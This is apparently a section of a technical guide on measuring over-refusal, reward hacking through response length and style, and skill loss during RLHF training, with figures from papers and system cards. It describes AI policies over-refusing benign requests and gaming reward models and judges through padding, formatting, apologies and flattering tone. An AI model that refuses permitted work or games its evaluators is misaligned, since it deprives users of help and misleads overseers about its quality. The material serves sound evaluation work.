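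Results on these sets can disagree sharply. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several models complied with harmless but alarming prompts, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The fine-tuned model was trained on 500 example answers to harmful, ordinary and borderline prompts. The steered model used SCANS, an earlier method that adjusts a model's internal activations to suppress needless refusals.

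| Test set | Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned | Gemma-7B-it, original | Gemma-7B-it, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 80 | 90 | 70 | 56 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 26 | 66 | 62 | 70 |
| PHTest | 55 | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| OKTest | 76 | 92 | 64 | 56 |
| CoCoNot | 72 | 88 | 77 | 84 |

The original Llama model failed to comply with 20% of the XSTest prompts and 74% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the test is named. Steering raised Gemma's compliance on two of the five test sets, including OR-Bench-Hard, and lowered it on the other three, including XSTest. A developer who tracked only one set could therefore have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on the set.

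Researchers still use XSTest in 2026, but it has become less informative. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the best method reached 95% compliance on it with the Llama model, which leaves little room to detect further gains. Its prompts have also been public for three years and can end up in training data. Chen and colleagues took some training examples from XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and PHTest and tested on the rest, so OKTest and CoCoNot, which they kept out of training, are stricter tests. Developers should check whether the reward model's preference data contain prompts from any of these sets.

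### Labelling the answers

A person or a program must decide which of the policy's answers are refusals. Four labels cover most cases. If a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a full refusal declines to answer. An evasion avoids the question and may advise the user to consult a professional. Partial help names one dangerous combination but omits others the user needs to know about, and a full answer names them all.

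Counting only full refusals can make a checkpoint look more helpful when it is actually less helpful. Suppose that, on 100 borderline prompts, an early checkpoint gives 6 refusals and 4 evasions, and a later one gives 2 refusals and 18 evasions. The refusal rate has fallen from 6% to 2%, but the number of prompts that get no useful help has doubled from 10 to 20.

The easiest way to label refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I can't help with". Keyword matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses evasions that contain none of the listed phrases and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then help fully as refusals. Optimisation can make both errors more common by changing how the policy phrases its answers. For example, if a policy were trained against the reward model described earlier, which overrated apologies, keyword matching would report more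 refusals even if the policy refused no more often.

A model classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can recognise an evasion or ignore an apology. It still makes errors, and these matter most when refusals are rare. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real refusals it detects) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of other answers it wrongly flags). The rate it reports is

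$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If the true refusal rate is 2% and the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured rate is $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0386$, or about 3.9%. On 900 benign prompts, the classifier would flag about 35 answers, and only 17 of them would be real refusals. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise to 5.7%, an increase of less than half. The relative error is much smaller on harmful prompts, where a true rate of 90% would be measured as 85.7%.

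Rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate, $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, but at low refusal rates this estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. The same 3.9% would give an estimate of 3.0% if the developer believed the false-positive rate was 1%, and 0.9% if they believed it was 3%. It is safer to have people read all 35 flagged answers, which takes little time, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed refusals. The developer should repeat this at late checkpoints, because the classifier's error rates can change as the policy's style changes.

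### How optimisation moves refusals

Anthropic ran into this problem early in its work on RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, raters chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the assistant and marked the more harmful answer. Many early policies then gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

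Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores were at the top end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. This makes sense because a policy can score well on harmful prompts by recognising them and giving one stock reply, whereas a helpful answer has to be different for every prompt.

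The rating method made the problem worse. Raters marked the more harmful answer, so the policy could learn from the data what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would be. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and proposed that raters in future choose the best reply to a harmful prompt.

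Optimisation can also push refusals in the opposite direction. When the team trained reward models on only one set of comparisons, the models did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data therefore tends to prefer the more harmful answer, and policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke. The balance of the preference data largely determines which of the two refusal rates worsens. Larger reward models were less sensitive to this balance. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight in training cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

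Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the problem to the raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. After one objectionable request, the earlier assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Single-prompt tests would not detect this, so developers should also follow a harmful request with a harmless one and record whether the policy answers it.

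*Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. The aim was an assistant that would decline harmful requests but explain its objections. The team told raters comparing the resulting models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. According to Bai and colleagues, this instruction is why the older model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not score further above the helpful-only model on harmlessness. Changing the rater instructions can therefore change a score even if the models stay the same, so developers should keep those instructions fixed throughout a run.

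### Competing rewards and the causes of over-refusal

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often just confirms a decision the model would have made anyway, though it ought to help the model distinguish a prompt that only sounds alarming from a harmful one. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models rarely considered how to fulfil a request, and when they did, their final answers also tended to be harmful.

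Kim and Kumar then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two opposing rewards. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap of 0.3, and gave the final answer a higher reward the safer it was. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. A model that can think through a harmful interpretation and still answer safely should have less need to refuse a prompt just because it contains an alarming word.

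In their first attempt, they added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole text. The safety of the final answers rose early and stayed high, but the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. A developer tracking only the safety of the final answers would have missed both problems. Rewarding each part of the text separately kept the harmful reasoning under control.

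The final model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with compliance on XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject, another set of borderline prompts. The version with the summed rewards scored 0.910, and a version without a reward for harmful reasoning scored 0.892. Each model's weights are the average from four training runs, so the comparison does not depend on a single run.

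The combined measure is a questionable choice. It is the quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, where $a$ is the share of attacks the model resists and $b$ is its compliance rate on harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, and a model that resisted every attack but complied with only 80% of harmless prompts would score slightly higher than one that achieved 90% on both. Anyone using such a score to choose a checkpoint should also look at the two rates separately.

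Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of over-refusal in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Each example has a gradient, which determines how a training step on it changes the model's weights. Refusals are highly repetitive, so the gradients of harmful examples point in similar directions and their effects add up. The question is what this does to a harmless but alarming prompt $x$. Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing it as

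$$m = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid x).$$

If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the harmful examples and $\eta$ the size of a training step, one step on those examples changes the preference by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g,$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for learning to refuse $x$ and learning to answer it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, $\bar g$ was more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$. Learning to refuse harmful prompts therefore tends to make the model refuse the harmless prompt too, even if every training example has the correct label.

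Their remedy, GOAL, removes the shared refusal directions from the updates for borderline prompts and trains the model to represent borderline and harmful prompts differently. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised compliance to 95% on XSTest and 77% on OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 90% and 66% after ordinary fine-tuning. The safety score stayed at 96% on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but fell from the original model's 99.8% to 98.6% on a second collection.

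Llama-2 dates from 2023 and refuses far more than current models do, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but not for judging how common over-refusal is today. The same mechanism may operate under reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

### Refusals in system cards

Developers publish refusal results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.08% (±0.09 points) of benign requests, while its predecessor, Opus 4, refused 0.05% (±0.07 points). The ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether over-refusal changed. On harmful requests, the share of harmless responses rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1.

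Measuring such low rates requires a very accurate grader, since one that wrongly flagged 2% of answers would have given a rate of about 2% for both models. The low rates also suggest the prompts were too easy to reveal small differences. In another card, Anthropic added harder sets of benign and harmful requests, which it described as experimental.

In the later cards, the two rates move together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused, but that it gave harmless responses to slightly fewer harmful requests than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The contrast was greater when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. It assisted with benign and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful uses) at the highest rate of any model tested, and refused malicious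 requests at the lowest. A developer who looked only at the first result would see an improvement, but both results are consistent with a general shift towards compliance.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon also includes refusal scores. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the Substack commentator thezvi describes them as better, but complains that elsewhere in its safety report Google switched between earlier models so that Argon always won the comparison. Using the same baseline model for every comparison avoids this problem.

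Some refusals come from separate safety classifiers rather than from the policy. Anthropic places such classifiers around its Claude Fable models, and when one blocks a request, a different model answers. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and said that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology.

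The 55% fall covers justified and mistaken blocks together, so it does not show how much over-refusal fell. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That would imply that most of the blocks that disappeared were mistakes, but only labelled requests could confirm this.

A developer tracking a training run should query the policy directly, without outside classifiers, and test the complete product separately. The system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) must also stay the same for every checkpoint. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

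### Whether a lower refusal rate is a gain

Developers usually present a lower refusal rate on benign prompts as an improvement, but deciding which prompts are benign is difficult. Refusing to write code that exploits a security flaw may be correct when the user is anonymous and an over-refusal when the user is a verified security researcher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and only approved organisations can use Mythos. The wording of a prompt isn't enough to determine whether a refusal is correct, so a test set needs to specify who is asking.

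A policy may refuse less because it has become easier to manipulate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A lower refusal rate on borderline prompts is convincing evidence of better judgement only if the policy's resistance to disguised harmful requests has not fallen.

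Graded labels resolve part of this dispute because they record what an answer contains as well as whether the policy refused. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, reports on "safe completions", which give as much help as they can without supplying anything dangerous. If a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's network, a safe completion might explain how to secure the user's own network.

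Safe partial answers make the refusal rate a poor measure of safety on harmful prompts. Suppose one checkpoint refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and gives dangerous help on the other 10. A later checkpoint refuses 60, gives safe partial answers to 34 and gives dangerous help on 6. The refusal rate fell by 30 points, yet the policy became safer. Developers should therefore track the share of dangerous answers directly and treat the refusal rate as additional information.

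Graded labels can be hard to assign, because deciding whether a partial answer is safe may require expert knowledge, and a long answer gives a grader more chances to miss a dangerous detail. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed responses than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A refusal rate would not detect this. A policy could also learn to give thin, cautious answers to all benign prompts, and a lenient grader would count these as safe completions. Tracking the share of benign prompts that get full answers would reveal this.

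The choice of grader also matters, since automated judges and users can rate the same refusal differently. A policy can even win judge comparisons by refusing. Whatever labels a developer chooses, it helps to save every checkpoint's answers. If the rules on acceptable help change during a run, the developer can relabel the earlier answers and avoid mistaking the rule change for a change in the policy.

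## Response length and style

Length is probably the easiest feature for a policy to exploit. A reward model can learn raters' preference for longer answers more easily than it can learn to check facts. The policy can then lengthen its answer to any prompt, without any new knowledge, just by making the end-of-sequence token less probable. Headings, bold text and emoji are almost as easy to add.

People and LLM judges can both favour longer answers, so a rising win rate may reflect better content, more text or both. Developers therefore need to record length and formatting from the start of a run and estimate what the win rate would be if neither had changed.

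### What to log

Average response length can hide changes that differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose the starting model uses about 200 tokens for every answer, and a later checkpoint uses 80 for simple questions and 320 for everything else. If half the prompts are simple, the average is still 200. The developer should save the length of every answer and plot the median with the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each kind of prompt needs its own plot, because growth of 160 tokens is unremarkable in an essay but suspicious in the answer to a question about a date.

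The truncation rate is the share of answers cut off at the system's maximum length. Once most answers hit the limit, the average length can hardly rise, so a flat length curve may only mean that most answers are being truncated. This happened late in Yang and colleagues' science run. Truncation can also lower a quality score, because an unfinished answer may lack its conclusion. For a model that writes out its reasoning first, the developer should log the reasoning and the final answer separately, because longer reasoning may improve accuracy without lengthening the text that the user has to read.

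The developer can track formatting by counting headings, list items, bold phrases and emoji. These counts rise as answers get longer, so the developer should also calculate them per 1,000 tokens. A 200-token answer with two bold phrases and a 400-token answer with four both have 10 per 1,000 tokens, so the policy is formatting at the same rate in both.

Stock phrases are harder to count because nobody knows in advance which ones the policy will start using. One solution is to take every sequence of three to six words in a checkpoint's answers, find the share of answers that contain it, subtract the same share for the starting model, and rank the sequences by the increase. If 30% of answers now open with the same phrase praising the question, compared with 1% before training, that phrase will rank high even if no one thought to look for it.

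### What early experiments found

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels).

They first sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. This gave the share of the reward gain that remained among answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered nothing but length,

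$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of exactly that length earned 1 and an answer half as long earned 0.5. The win rates in the table are against the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
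| Average tokens before and after standard training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more than half of the comparisons, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that this was likely because the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and in the few on which they became confident, the longer answer was usually the preferred one. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. On Stack, more of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, but the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by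 writing more.

Training on length alone changed more than the length of the answers. The win rates came from language models simulating human raters, which may favour length, but on WebGPT the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues instead drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%. The team suggests that the KL penalty prevented the policy from padding its answers with repetition and so pushed it towards more descriptive ones. The experiment does show that, by this measure, training with these reward models worked hardly any better than rewarding length and ignoring content.

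Three obvious remedies (a stronger KL penalty, an explicit length penalty and removing long answers from training) all gave lower rewards than standard training, and in several cases the policy failed to learn at all. Balancing the comparisons, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, it produced a policy whose answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, and which beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

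### Controlling length does not stop overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives developers reason to doubt that controlling length removes the main danger. The paper studies methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policies summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones.

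Researchers added a length correction to the training objective for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. As they allowed the policy to move further from the starting model, its win rate rose and then fell, with or without the correction. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the policy could evidently exploit more than length.

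Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of an answer predicted the policy's implicit reward, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable training had made the answer. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and when the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features first. If so, a tight KL limit does not stop a policy from exploiting length, and developers should track length even in short runs with a tight limit.

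### Plotting the score against length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to compare training methods when the judge may favour long answers. They trained policies with many settings and plotted each as a point, with average answer length on the horizontal axis and the LLM judge's score on the vertical. The best scores at each length form a boundary. A method is better if its boundary is higher at the same length, not if it only produces longer answers.

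Chen and colleagues used this plot to test a reward model, also called ODIN, that gives each answer two scores. Training makes one score follow length and the other independent of it, and the policy then learns only from the second. With both reinforcement learning algorithms tested, ODIN's boundary was higher than an ordinary reward model's. A length penalty also raised the boundary, but by less. They treat length as an indicator of the amount of reward hacking. That is reasonable for the verbosity they studied, but the DPO results show that length isn't a general indicator.

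A developer can use the same plot for the checkpoints of a single run if there is something to compare them with, such as the starting model instructed to give longer or shorter answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, so its win rate was 50% by definition. Asking it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

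A developer can ask the starting model for concise, normal and detailed answers, plot the human win rate of each set against its average length, and draw a line through the three points. If later checkpoints lie on that line, training has raised the win rate no more than a sentence in the prompt would have. A checkpoint clearly above the line has improved in some way that such a prompt doesn't explain. Differences in win rate along the line still partly reflect real quality, because a detailed answer often contains more useful information than a concise one.

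### Comparing only answers of similar length

The most direct correction is to calculate the win rate only from pairs whose answers are close in length, say within 10% of each other.

Suppose that a checkpoint beats the starting model in 60% of comparisons:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Win rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 40% | 51% | 20.4 points |
| Checkpoint's answer longer | 60% | 66% | 39.6 points |
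| All | 100% | 60% | 60 points |

The checkpoint's win rate is 60%, 10 points above an even result, and the pairs with longer answers account for 9.6 of those points. Among answers of similar length, the two models win almost equally often. This evidence does not justify announcing the win rate as an improvement in content.

The 51% also doesn't rule out an improvement in content. If the test had 1,000 prompts, only 400 pairs would be left, and the 95% margin of error on their win rate would be about 5 points either way. The pairs of similar length may also come from different kinds of prompts than the rest. For example, they might be mostly arithmetic questions, which both models answer briefly and correctly, while the longer answers are explanations in which the checkpoint is better. Splitting the pairs by kind of prompt would reveal this. Drawing several answers from each model for every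 prompt and matching those of similar length would also help, because more prompts would remain in the comparison.

Dubois and colleagues tested a related method, the length-balanced win rate. It averages the model's win rate on pairs where its answer is longer and its win rate on pairs where its answer is shorter. Each group counts for half, even if it contains very few pairs, so the method is unstable when one model almost always writes more, as in the example above. It is also easy to manipulate. The team cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest intact, which raised the length-balanced score by 40.8 points.

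### Regression with a length term

A regression can use every pair. It estimates how much length contributes to the judge's choices and then calculates what the win rate would be if that contribution were zero. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits this formula to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

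As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function; $m$ is the model and $b$ is the baseline. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight the regression gives to length. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$.

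After fitting the formula, the developer deletes the length term and averages over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose the model's general advantage is 0.1, the length weight is 0.6 and the prompt is of average difficulty, so the last term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) = 0.46$. The formula predicts a win 64% of the time, because $\sigma(0.1 + 0.46) = 0.64$. Without the length term, the prediction is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%.

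The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, normal and detailed instructions. The ranking of models also came closer to the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from anonymous models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

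That increase is good but not conclusive evidence that the judge gave length more weight than people did, since the test for a difference between the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07. The comparison also involved 38 models that differed greatly in ability. Neighbouring checkpoints differ far less, so a method that ranks those models well might still rank checkpoints wrongly.

The correction may also fail late in a run, when the answers have grown most. If a checkpoint's answers are on average 600 tokens longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 150, the hyperbolic tangent is above 0.99 for most pairs. The length term is then nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate it from the model's general advantage. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of $\phi$ to stop anyone from raising a score by truncating weak answers, so the regression will tend to attribute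 the advantage to the model rather than to length. Adding the starting model's detailed answers as a second baseline would give the regression some pairs of similar length.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes. The leaderboard already used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, style control adds four features of each pair to the same regression: the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. For answers A and B, each difference starts as

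$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B},$$

and LMSYS, the group that ran the site, then normalises it so that the four weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens it is 0.02, while between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a developer who controls only for formatting will mistake part of the effect of length for a preference for lists.

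The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Unlike the AlpacaEval method, style control uses one length weight for all models, so the estimate draws on every vote and still works if one model always writes long responses. Its disadvantage is that it assumes extra text helps every model equally. If one policy's extra text is padding and another's is useful detail, the shared weight will be wrong for both. A developer can apply the same regression to a training run by pooling the comparisons from all checkpoints and a few outside models.

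### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the release of Llama 4 Maverick and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned this version for human votes and released a different one for download.

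Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental.

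In the published comparisons, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version was more concise. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quoted a social media post saying that the downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, though a user's post is weak evidence for the exact rank.

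Meta did not explain in its announcement how it had tuned the experimental version, and the two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap in rank can't be attributed to style alone. But the episode does show that human votes can become a proxy like any other once a developer optimises for them.

### Newer measurements of the bias

Arena later extended its correction to emoji and tone. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. When the regression included emoji and tone, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. A developer who logs only length and formatting would miss a drift towards enthusiasm.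 Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard of human preferences, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

Preferences also vary between users. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed LMArena votes and found that users differed mainly over features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. A single weight for length averages over people who want more text and people who want less.

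*Style Outweighs Substance* found a related problem with LLM judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Rubric-based rewards are not safe either, since responses became less concise in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

These figures don't give the length bias of any particular reward model, and the correlations from 2023 may be too high or too low for a current one. Developers can measure the bias before training. They can draw eight answers to each of several hundred prompts and calculate the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did. They can also split the held-out comparisons by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer. A reward model that is right on 85% of the first group and 45% of the second has an overall accuracy of 69% if the first group makes up 60% of the data. That overall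 accuracy looks normal, even though the reward model does worse than chance when raters preferred the shorter answer.

Editing the answers gives the clearest result, because the content stays the same. The developer adds a paragraph that repeats part of an answer, or turns its prose into a list, and scores it again. If the repetition raises the reward by 0.8 on average, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would prefer the padded version 69% of the time. That seems implausible, and a policy trained on this reward will probably learn to repeat itself. The test is worth repeating on answers from late checkpoints.

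### Whether the correction removes real quality

Longer answers are sometimes better, and critics of length control object that it penalises them unfairly. Suppose training teaches a policy to add a necessary 50-token warning to every answer about medicines, and raters prefer the answers that include it. A regression will find that longer answers win and attribute at least part of the improvement to length. LMSYS concedes the general point. A worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate, and a regression on existing votes cannot separate the two effects.

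The correction can also favour answers that are too short. Claude 3 Opus wrote much shorter answers than the baseline on AlpacaEval, and length control raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. Some of that increase fairly compensates for the judge's bias towards longer answers. But the correction would also raise the score of a policy whose answers had become shorter because they left out useful information.

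Developers should report both win rates because they measure different things. The raw win rate estimates how often judges prefer a model's answers as written. The length-controlled rate estimates how often they would prefer them if both answers were equally long, and Dubois and colleagues state that this is an assumption about what the benchmark's user wants to know. When both rates rise, the improvement probably does not depend on length. When only the raw rate rises, the extra text is responsible in some way, and developers have to find out whether it is useful.

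An experiment can settle that question better than a regression. LMSYS named randomised trials as a next step for its own leaderboard, and most developers can run a small one. They take 100 comparisons that the checkpoint won with a longer answer, and an editor cuts each answer to the length of its rival while keeping as much useful content as possible. Raters then judge either the full or the shortened version, chosen at random, against the same rival. If the shortened answers win just as often, the extra text was padding. If they win less often, the raters may have wanted the content that was cut or may simply like long answers. To help distinguish the two, raters also list anything important that the answer lacks. When the shortened medical answers lose and the raters' lists mention the missing warning, the developer has good reason to accept the extra 50 tokens.

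## Capability tests for skill loss

A policy can get worse at arithmetic or translation while its answers keep a sensible length and style. All its skills depend on the same weights, so an update that raises the reward on chat prompts can also change how it translates. If no training prompt asks for a translation, neither the reward nor the KL penalty will show the change, because developers calculate both on answers to training prompts. Raters may miss it too, since human approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Lambert quotes a 2023 report on the Qwen models, whose developers found that DPO improved results with human raters but lowered benchmark scores.

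To detect skill loss, developers need a fixed set of tests with checkable answers. Typical tests include mathematics problems with known results, programming tasks graded by unit tests, factual questions, instructions that a program can verify (such as a word limit) and translations compared with a reference. Developers should run these tests on the starting model and every saved checkpoint, using identical prompts, sampling settings, length limits and grading code.

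Small differences in the prompt can matter more than training does. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. One of the paper's models gave truthful and informative answers to 75% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With a different prompt, which included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the same model did so for 38% of the questions.

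### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose the starting model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a checkpoint answers 670. If we treat these as two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{1000}} = 0.021,$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 4.1 points. The fall of 3 points could then be chance.

But both models answered the same questions, so we can compare them one question at a time. Let $l$ be the share of questions that only the starting model got right, $g$ the share that only the checkpoint got right, and $n$ the number of questions. The change in accuracy is $g - l$, and its standard error is

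$$\sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

If the checkpoint lost 50 questions and gained 20, the standard error is 0.0083 and the margin is 1.6 points, so the same fall of 3 points is clearly larger than chance would explain. The paired calculation is more precise because some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would have to contain about 6,200 questions to achieve the same margin. Pairing also gives the developer a list of the 50 lost questions to read.

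When a model's answers vary between runs, the developer can draw several answers to each question and compare the shares of correct answers. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Drawing more answers per question reduces the noise from this variation but does not make up for having few questions.

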